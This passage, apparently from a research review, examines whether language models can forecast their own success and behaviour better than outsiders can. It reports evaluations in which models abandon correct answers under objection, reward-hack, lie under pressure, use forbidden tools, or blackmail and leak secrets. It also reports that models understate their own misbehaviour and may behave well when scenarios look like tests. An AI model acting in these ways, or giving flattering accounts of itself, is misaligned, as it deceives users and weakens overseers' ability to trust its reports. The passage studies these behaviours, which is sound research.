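The two scales matched only partially, with a correlation of 0.59 across all the SQuAD questions. Moran and Whiting then kept only the contested questions, those that 10% to 90% of models got right and 10% to 90% expected to get right. The correlation fell to 0.23. It also fell from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH and from 0.21 to zero on MATH. The models were better at recognising questions that almost all or almost none of them could answer than at sorting the ones in between.

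Some of this fall is expected because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. For example, halving the spread of one variable would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.34.

#### When two models disagree

Self-knowledge could explain some of the variation that a shared sense of difficulty does not. Moran and Whiting tested this with their pairwise measure, which correlates the difference between two models' forecasts with the difference between their results. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average over all pairs was small on each dataset: 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. For example, suppose two models have the same accuracy and the same share of yes forecasts. Their forecasts differ on 300 of 1,000 questions,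 their results differ on 300, and both differ on 90. At 0.037, the model that forecast yes would be the one that succeeded on about 51 of those 90 questions, compared with 45 by chance.

Even this weak relationship came largely from stronger models being more confident than weaker ones. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. If one of two equally capable models predicted that it would succeed and the other predicted that it would fail, a user couldn't tell from those forecasts which was more likely to succeed.

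#### Asking every model instead of one

The researchers also compared a model's forecasts with the average forecast of all the models. For each benchmark, they picked one model with typical accuracy and confidence, or two for SQuAD, and asked it about every question 20 times. They used the share of yes answers as the model's own forecast. For the average, they used one forecast from each model.

The table gives the AUROC of both, and of a simple classifier the researchers fitted to the model's past results. The classifier used surface features of the question and of the explanation that came with the forecast, such as length, the number of digits and words like "maybe".

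| Benchmark | Model | Its own forecast | Average forecast of all models | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

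The average did better in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. This is useful in practice, because asking 20 models for a yes or no is usually much cheaper than having them all attempt the task. But averaging cancels individual errors, so the average could do better even if each model had some private self-knowledge.

The classifier beat the model's own forecast in four cases. On LegalBench, Gemini's forecasts were slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that read only the question reached 0.66, and adding features of Gemini's explanation raised this to 0.79. The explanation seems to contain clues that the final yes or no doesn't reflect. The classifier had the advantage of past results, which the model hadn't seen, but a classifier fitted to one benchmark was usually close to chance on another.

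### Solving the problem while forecasting

On MATH, differences between forecasts predicted differences in results, even for models with similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had reasoning training, where the median value was 0.129. The relationship wasn't statistically significant in pairs where both models or neither had reasoning training.

The prompt asked only for a brief explanation of the model's confidence, but many reasoning models worked through the problem in their explanation and based their yes-or-no forecast on how the attempt went. To detect this, the researchers checked each response for five signs: phrases such as "therefore" or "we get", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute" or "simplify", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They counted a response with at least three of these signs as an attempt to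 solve the problem. They had no labelled examples to test this rule on and checked a sample by hand, but they report a clear difference between reasoning models and other models.

This explains why a reasoning model would forecast better than a model that doesn't try the problem. It is less clear why two reasoning models show no relationship. If both try a problem and only one finds the answer, that model ought to give the higher forecast. Moran and Whiting say they would expect no signal when both models are computing the answer. Other possible explanations are that models rarely notice when a trial attempt has failed, or that strong reasoning models seldom get different results on the 500 MATH problems.

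#### How much a trial attempt helps

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how reasoning affects a model's confidence, though they asked for the confidence along with the answer, not before it. They controlled how much a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could reason about 270 questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, which rose to 0.80 after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed how many answers were right but still raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, so the improvement wasn't just a by-product of better answers.

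*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't use extended reasoning, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' confidence was more accurate in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one factual test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64). The benefit came from considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Prompting models to reason about their confidence helped much less.

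Yoon and colleagues interpret this behaviour as an ability of reasoning models to express confidence. Moran and Whiting think it lets the model avoid needing self-knowledge, since the model is doing the task instead of judging whether it could.

More reasoning doesn't always help models judge their own answers. According to *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), reasoning before answering made models more confident, especially when they were wrong. Liu and colleagues' survey also cites work in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their self-assessments less accurate. A model that attempts a problem first can be misled by a wrong but convincing solution, much as coding agents can be misled by their own plausible patches.

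### Does a trial attempt count as self-knowledge?

Moran and Whiting's definition excludes trial attempts. They are looking for a capacity to judge one's abilities without using them, as when someone can tell that they know a name before recalling it.

A looser definition of introspection would include forecasts based on trial attempts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Their example is a model that correctly works out its sampling temperature from the text it has just written. A forecast based on a trial attempt has a similar causal chain, because the model's abilities determine how the attempt goes, and the attempt determines the forecast.

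Comșa and Shanahan also cite philosophical accounts in which people know their own minds roughly as they know other people's, for instance by simulating what they would do. A person who is asked whether they can solve a crossword clue will probably try to solve it. If that counts as self-knowledge in a person, ruling it out in a model seems arbitrary.

Song and colleagues argue that a model which prompts itself and draws conclusions from the result has no special access to itself, because a third party could prompt the model and draw the same conclusions with no more computation. Podolak and Verma provide some support for this. They gave the DeepSeek model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which achieved an AUROC of 0.84 in predicting whether the answer was right, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own confidence. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.57, though, so each may contain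 information the other lacks.

The answer depends on what the outside forecaster is allowed to do. A forecaster who has only the model's track record and the text of the task doesn't know how a trial attempt would go, so a model's forecast based on such an attempt can give her new information. If she can run the model herself, she can get that information without the model's forecast.

A user who only wants a good forecast doesn't need to decide which definition is right, but she does need to consider how much work the forecast takes. Trying a mathematics problem takes about as much work as solving it, so she may as well ask for the answer and then for the model's confidence in it. She could also have the model answer several times and check how often the answers agree. Podolak and Verma found that the spread of ten short answers predicted errors at least as well as the model's confidence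 after a similar amount of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.72 over all their questions.

A trial is more useful when it takes much less work than the job or when a failed job does damage. The coding agent could try its repair on a copy of the login service before anyone lets it change the real one. The forecast might then be worth the effort, even though an engineer who watched the trial could have made the same forecast.

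### How strong is the negative result?

Several features of Moran and Whiting's study could have hidden some self-knowledge. The comparisons between models used one yes-or-no forecast per question. If one model's estimate of its chance of success is 55% and another's is 95%, both forecasts are yes and the difference counts as zero. The researchers chose this format because models from different companies use percentage scales differently, which would make their forecasts hard to compare. They collected repeated forecasts only for the seven cases in the table of averages, most of which involve older models.

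The researchers also removed the Wikipedia passages that SQuAD questions were written to accompany, and the answer options from MMLU-Pro questions. This probably made some questions ambiguous, so a model might know the subject well and still fail because it guessed wrong about what the question referred to. Moran and Whiting acknowledge this problem but argue that errors affecting every model equally shouldn't distort comparisons between models. Such errors can still make results more random, which weakens any relationship between forecasts and success.

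It is also unclear how much data the most important comparisons use. The test on models of similar accuracy left out many pairs and used only questions on which between 25% and 75% of models succeeded. With so few questions and pairs, finding no significant relationship doesn't rule out a small one. The paper reports 1,015 contested questions for the drop from 0.59 to 0.23 on SQuAD, but it gives the size of the whole SQuAD sample as 1,000.

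Xiao and colleagues' study doesn't have these weaknesses. It used probabilities and about 3,500 test questions, and it also found little or no advantage. Yes-or-no answers and missing passages therefore probably don't fully explain the negative result.

Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, which complicates both studies. Ashuach and colleagues argue that earlier negative conclusions, including that of Xiao and colleagues, may therefore be premature. An advantage that exists only on questions where one model succeeds and another fails could easily shrink to the AUROC difference of about 0.01 that Xiao and colleagues found. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only those questions, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better than probes on other models' activations for factual questions, and no better for mathematics.

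A model may also need training before its forecasts reflect what is specific to it. Yang and colleagues trained models whose decisions appear to track their own competence. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that trained forecasts on unfamiliar topics followed how strongly a model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right. They didn't test whether another model could have made the same forecasts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than other models' explanations were.

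Xiao and colleagues and Moran and Whiting compare the accuracy of a model's own forecast with that of other models' forecasts, but neither reports whether adding the model's own forecast improves a prediction that already uses the others. In the memory experiments of the 1980s, students' feelings of knowing were less accurate than a base rate taken from other people, yet still added information to it. The same may also be true of a model whose forecasts are less accurate than the average forecast of 20 models.

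## Does a model read its own track record better than an outsider does?

In the most direct test of this question, Blandfort and Pawar showed language models part of their own record and asked them to predict the rest. Other models given the same record did at least as well. The large comparisons of success forecasts had left open whether a model's forecasts add anything to other models' results, and Blandfort and Pawar found that they add a little.

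The study covers nine evaluations. One measures accuracy on academic questions. The others measure behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, lying under pressure, or breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer. Each evaluation measures a model's rate in several situations. For accuracy, the situations are academic subjects, and the rate is the share of 20 questions that the model answers correctly.

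Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of the last three both with reasoning off and with a little reasoning, which makes twelve entries. They compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. Each method's score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations, so it measures how well the method identifies where a behaviour is more common, not whether its percentages are right. A method that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar chose prompts and settings on some of the situations, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the remaining situations.

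### From a description to the exact questions

In the version with the least information, a model saw only a description of a situation, such as a user disagreeing with its correct answer to a law question, and had to predict in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. In other versions, it also saw its measured rates in other situations, or the exact questions the researchers had used to measure it. The table gives the average correlations, with a dash where no matching comparison exists.

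| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Outside analyst | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| The model's results in other situations | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Averaging gives the other models an advantage, so a one-to-one comparison is fairer. In that comparison, a model's answers about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

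The best predictor used no model's answers at all. The average of other models' measured rates in each situation had a correlation of 0.53.

Addressing the model as "you" might have led it to answer the general question about itself, so Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. For the six smaller models, the correlations when given a description were then 0.07 for questions about the model itself and 0.06 for questions about agents in general. When given the exact questions instead, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.38.

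### Reading the record

The comparison with the outside analyst matters most to a user who keeps a log. The analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same record as the model and knew which model had produced it. The analyst's correlation was about 0.10 higher than the model's, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

To rule out that Claude Sonnet 4 was just better at reading data, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five, on five evaluations. The average correlation was 0.24 for models reading their own records and 0.25 for models reading another's. Reading its own record gave a model an advantage of no more than 0.02 on any evaluation, so the useful information was in the record, and any capable reader could extract it.

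This fits the earlier findings on success. Models in the contract experiment didn't correct their forecasts after seeing their wins and losses, and predictors trained on graded answers did about equally well whichever model they were built on. The user with 100 logged bugs has no reason to prefer the agent that fixed them and could give her log to whichever model analyses data best.

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), a study of preferences, points the same way. Ten models answered 110 questions that each offered two options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. For each model, either that model or a different one then wrote a description of its preferences from a record of its choices on other questions. Other models received this description as instructions and answered the 110 questions. On the study's scale, a model matches its own earlier choices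 at 0.98, and unrelated models match each other at about 0.89. On average, neither kind of description brought the other models' choices closer to those of the model described.

Giving the other models a plain list of the first model's 110 answers raised the match to about 0.96, which shows they could follow instructions. But the record in the main version was poor material, because every question in it had failed a check that models choose the same option whichever is listed first. A version built from more stable questions gave no average gain either.

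### Success across academic subjects

Accuracy is the only evaluation that measures success, and it has to be interpreted differently from the others. When models were given only a description of the subject, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual accuracy. Showing them their own record in other subjects raised this to 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the analyst. Showing them the exact questions raised it to 0.43. But asking them about AI agents in general did nearly as well, at 0.40, and other models' average accuracy in each subject had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' actual accuracy.

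These figures provide little evidence about whether models have private self-knowledge, because only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. If a model knew everything that sets its accuracy apart from other models', and nothing else, its forecasts would correlate with its actual accuracy at only √0.04, or 0.2, even with perfect measurements. Adding this knowledge to other models' results would raise the correlation from 0.98 to 1. The test couldn't have detected such a gain, because it used 23 subjects, and a correlation over so few can be off by about 0.2 by chance.

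Averaging over a subject also hides which questions a model will miss, which is what a user most wants to know. Two models might each answer 14 of 20 chemistry questions correctly but miss different ones. Even if each model could predict which ones it would miss, both would forecast a score of 70%, and the evaluation would show no difference between them.

The earlier evidence that models underrate their general ability but are overconfident about single tasks came from separate studies. In this study, the same models underestimated their accuracy by 8 percentage points when they saw only a description of the subject and overestimated it by 7 points when they saw the questions.

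There were also signs that models' forecasts draw on their own processing even when the question is about another model. On the situations used for choosing settings, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact academic questions and asked how another, named model would do. The answers correlated more with the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). This is private information of a kind, but a model that uses it in every forecast isn't distinguishing itself from others. In the final test, models' forecasts of their own accuracy fitted their own results barely better than other models' results (0.43 against 0.40).

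### What remains after the controls

The strictest check is whether a forecast still helps once other models' actual results are known. Forecasts made from a description alone didn't (partial correlation 0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14). Forecasts made from the exact questions helped slightly, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), which explains between 1% and 2% of the variation that other models' results leave unexplained. This correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation, compared with about 44 expected by chance.

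Most of this remainder comes from two evaluations, sycophancy (partial correlation 0.21) and DiscrimEval (0.15). DiscrimEval measures whether a model's decision about, say, a loan changes with the applicant's age, sex or race. The table gives the ordinary correlations for all nine evaluations, with the exact questions shown.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Situations tested | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other models' actual results |
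|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Accuracy on academic questions | 23 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 23 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by demographic group | 33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 9 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
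| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 7 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Passing the customer to a human | 7 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 24 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

A small amount of self-knowledge would be easiest to find in sycophancy and DiscrimEval, because both involve short exchanges and many situations, and models differ on them more than on accuracy. But on both, asking models about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking them about themselves, which suggests that the models were using information in the questions that anyone could read.

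A more direct check by Blandfort and Pawar supports this. They subtracted each model's answer about agents in general from its answer about itself, and compared the result with how far the model's behaviour departed from the other models' average. If asking about "you" led models to use self-knowledge, these two differences should rise together. In four versions of the check, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none differed reliably from zero.

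On the situations used to choose settings, a weighted mix of a model's forecasts and other models' results generally did no better than the stronger of the two alone. The main exception was DiscrimEval, with a rise from 0.49 to 0.53.

### First-person answers are flattering

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when given a description. On DiscrimEval, where neither a higher nor a lower rate is flattering, their answers were almost the same.

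Working from a description of PropensityBench, every model predicted that it would use the forbidden tool 0% of the time in every situation, which was on average 42 percentage points too low. Explaining exactly what an evaluation measures can also lower a model's prediction of its own misbehaviour. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer in 75% of cases, but its prediction fell to zero once the prompt described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points.

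The models might have accurate estimates of their own rates but conceal them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys of people, in which respondents say only how many actions on a list they would take, so they never admit to any particular one. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour gave a correlation of 0.22, perhaps because the model doesn't have to admit to a rate. The researchers think a model asked "would you" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", but tends to estimate how often something happens when asked about agents in general.

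Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking the general question, about agents in general rather than the model itself, where nobody can measure the behaviour directly. The general question reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it didn't make the estimates more accurate overall. The typical error, ignoring direction, was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. On reward hacking, models' descriptions of themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their descriptions of agents in general were 31 points too high. A lower average bias across many evaluations is therefore of little use to someone who needs a single estimate. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis of flattery after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned.

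Models also misreport habits that involve no wrongdoing. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 14 models went about everyday tasks, including whether they asked the user questions before answering, and then had each model pick its typical behaviour from a list. The models named their most common behaviour for 51% of 23 habits, compared with 33% for random choice. Individual models ranged from 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some mismatches may be labelling errors, since the model that labelled the behaviour agreed with human judges only 84% of the time.

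### Larger models and more reasoning

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller models. On four evaluations with short exchanges, their correlations from a description were 0.02 higher, but the interval (−0.12 to 0.17) is too wide to rule out a real improvement. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Across all twelve entries, those with higher accuracy on the academic questions tended to describe themselves better (a correlation of 0.48), but this could also be chance.

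A little reasoning helped two of the three larger models when they saw the exact questions, and it helped them more when they were asked about AI agents in general than about themselves. GPT-5.5's correlation rose by 0.06 for questions about itself and by 0.26 for those about agents in general. Reasoning seems to have made the models better at working out how any AI system would respond.

### Training on a record changes the behaviour

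If models can't describe their own track record accurately, developers can try to train them to. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own measured behaviour and tested them on 40 categories of question left out of the training. The models had to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no", a difference that varies from one model to another.

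Training improved the predictions, but it also changed the quirk, so the predictions have to be compared with the model's behaviour both before and after training.

| Model | Forecasts and behaviour before training | New forecasts and new behaviour | New forecasts and old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
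| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

After training, Qwen's forecasts described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that could change the behaviour again. Gemma changed so little that one round of training was almost enough. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama, which changed most, also partly describes its old behaviour, although the correlations they report for it suggest the opposite.

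Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On DiscrimEval, training raised the correlation between Gemma's descriptions of itself and its actual behaviour by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's rose by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. The trained models showed no consistent gains on accuracy or sycophancy.

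Blandfort and Pawar also tried a kind of training that *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) introduced, in which a model learns to predict properties of its own next response, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general behaviour barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that a model computes its next response as it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the forecast. The rate of a behaviour across many situations isn't present in any single computation. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, it may be easier to train a model to forecast its success on one question than to describe a general tendency, at least when it can answer the question in a single step.

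### Weaknesses of the study

Of the 13 results that Blandfort and Pawar predicted in advance, nine held, one held partly and three failed. One failure weakens the case for self-knowledge. In the situations used to choose settings, models' answers had matched their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, by 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on accuracy. In the final test, these differences fell to −0.11 and 0.03. Another failure leaves the case more open, because they had expected to show that any advantage for larger models was very small, but couldn't.

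The evidence is thinnest for agents that act over many steps, where a model may have the most to know about itself. In the airline evaluations, most of the reliable variation in behaviour is specific to each model. But the models saw only the opening of each conversation, so their forecasts may have failed because long interactions are hard to predict. Each airline evaluation also had only seven situations in the final test, and a correlation over seven points must exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant. Models did better on these evaluations when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did.

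The study also can't establish whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let anyone die in the agentic misalignment scenarios, so the researchers excluded those results because there was no variation to predict. If the models behaved well because the scenarios looked like tests, their measured record could be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use, for outsiders and the models alike.

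## Do a model's internal activations hold information that its forecasts leave out?

A model's activations hold more information about whether it will succeed than its stated forecasts do. But another model that reads the same question has most of that information too. The information specific to one model is small, and so far researchers have found it only for factual questions.

### Training a probe

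A language model processes text through layers that each turn one long list of numbers into another. At the last token of a question, these numbers can reflect the whole question but none of the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the numbers at that token to predict success in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They gave each model tens of thousands of trivia questions, recorded its activations at the last token of each question, then let it answer and marked the answers. Next they averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right (*μ*₁) and those it got wrong (*μ*₀). The direction from wrong to right is *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, and a new question with activations *h* gets the score

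(*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the activations look more like those for questions the model got right. The best layer usually lay between the middle and the end of the stack. A probe trained on 160 questions already worked well, and one trained on 2,560 matched one trained on 48,540.

The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an assessor trained on the same trivia results but given only an embedding of each question's text. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

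| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Probes trained on trivia worked on other factual questions and on simple sums, but barely worked on word problems. When a model answered "I don't know", its probe score tended to be very low. Some high-scoring wrong answers were near misses, such as a birth year for the writer A. A. Milne that was off by ten years.

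The probe has an unfair advantage over the model's stated confidence, because it was trained on thousands of marked answers and the model saw none. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three of its domains, though only modestly in mathematics.

Some of what probes recover is also available in a model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and many services let users see these probabilities. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of the information that a model's activations contain but its answers leave out is already present in its output margin, which is how strongly its probabilities favour one response over another. The main problem was that the cutoff for choosing between responses was in the wrong place. If a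 model labels nearly every answer "correct" but gives that label a lower probability when the answer is wrong, a user can raise the cutoff for accepting the label without looking inside the model.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about a model's own abilities that isn't in the meaning of the question, because the assessor did worse on new subjects. But a text embedding is a poor substitute for an outside predictor with relevant knowledge. A second language model may recognise an obscure city as well as the first does, so its activations are a fairer comparison.

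### A model's own activations against another model's

Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). They left out the documents that normally come with HotpotQA, so the models had to answer from memory.

For each model, the researchers trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other two models and of an embedding model of similar size. All the probes predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. They measured AUROC at every fifth layer and averaged the results.

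Across all the questions, a model's own activations didn't consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's were slightly better at predicting its success on factual questions, but they were usually the best at predicting the other models' success too, so they probably just represent questions better.

On the disagreement subsets, where one model succeeds and the other fails, probes did better with a model's own activations than with another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. On mathematics, other models' activations did about as well or better. The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreement subsets only for testing, so that no probe could learn to reverse the other model's results.

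The researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen 3 32B, both as a model to predict and as a stronger source of outside activations. The table shows how much higher the AUROC on the disagreement subsets was for a model's own activations than for the best of the others. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model being predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
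| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The larger model shows the same pattern as the smaller ones, except on Mintaka. Seven of the nine factual results for the smaller models remain significant when the larger model is included.

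Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, not that accuracy rises by five percentage points. On TriviaQA, Gemma's gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap, so the gap was about 0.50. The outside probe therefore had an AUROC of about 0.50, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53.

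For the other significant results, the same calculation gives AUROCs for a model's own probe from just under 0.5 to about 0.57, or about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer for each comparison. The same kind of probe reached 0.71 to 0.80 on the full factual datasets. Most of the information about success in a model's activations must therefore be shared with other models, since the probe does little better than chance when the shared information no longer helps.

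These low figures also weaken the case for private self-knowledge, because on this subset even random guessing can beat an outside probe. The best evidence for such knowledge comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, whose own probe was clearly above chance on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

Ashuach and colleagues considered whether the advantage arises because questions on which models disagree are unusual or hard. They rejected this explanation because the outside probes lost much more accuracy on those questions than the models' own probes did. But the outside probes would have lost more anyway, since the signal they had learned from the other model predicted the wrong outcome on those questions.

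Results from individual layers are more convincing. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations was about zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the layers, and generally grew from there. This pattern would be expected if the advantage came from recalling facts, since early layers mostly handle the surface of the text. On MATH, the difference stayed around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside activations were usually better. The MATH result is based on at least 2,500 disagreements for each pair of the smaller models, but GSM1K had only 142 to 216, so its result is weaker evidence.

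The researchers also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained new probes on the model's activations for these lists. The new probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about half on Mintaka. Much of the signal is therefore familiarity with the people and things in a question. They also kept about three-quarters of the advantage on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" suggests a harder problem. The lists were useless on GSM1K, because a term like "savings account" can appear in an easy problem or a hard one.

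### What people find hard and what the model finds hard

How hard a problem is for people is public information, and a model's activations represent it very well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which have difficulty scores based on the results of large numbers of secondary-school students. They also had language models attempt each problem repeatedly to measure each model's success rate on it. They then trained probes on activations from just before the answer to predict either the human difficulty score or the model's success rate.

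The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual values. The word-frequency columns show how well a simple predictor does when its only input is which words a problem contains. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: word frequencies | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: word frequencies |
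|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Every probe predicted how hard students find a problem better than it predicted the model's own success. Some of this gap comes from how the two were measured, since the human scores summarise many students while GPT-OSS's success rates come from only five attempts per problem. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, and the gap is still more than 0.2.

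The activations contain information beyond the human difficulty score. At every level of effort, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's results predicted its failures better than that score did. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations encode difficulty specific to the model. The activations could equally encode what is hard for language models in general, since the researchers didn't train probes on one model's activations to predict another's success.

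As reasoning effort rises, the correlation between the activation-based predictions and the model's own success falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to read from the activations. But the word-frequency predictor, which doesn't use activations, got worse by a similar amount. GPT-OSS solved 84% of the problems at high effort, compared with 60% at low effort, so it had fewer failures to predict, and its success rates on most problems were probably close to 100%. Problems with such similar success rates are harder to rank by any method, and with only five attempts per problem, much of the remaining variation is chance.

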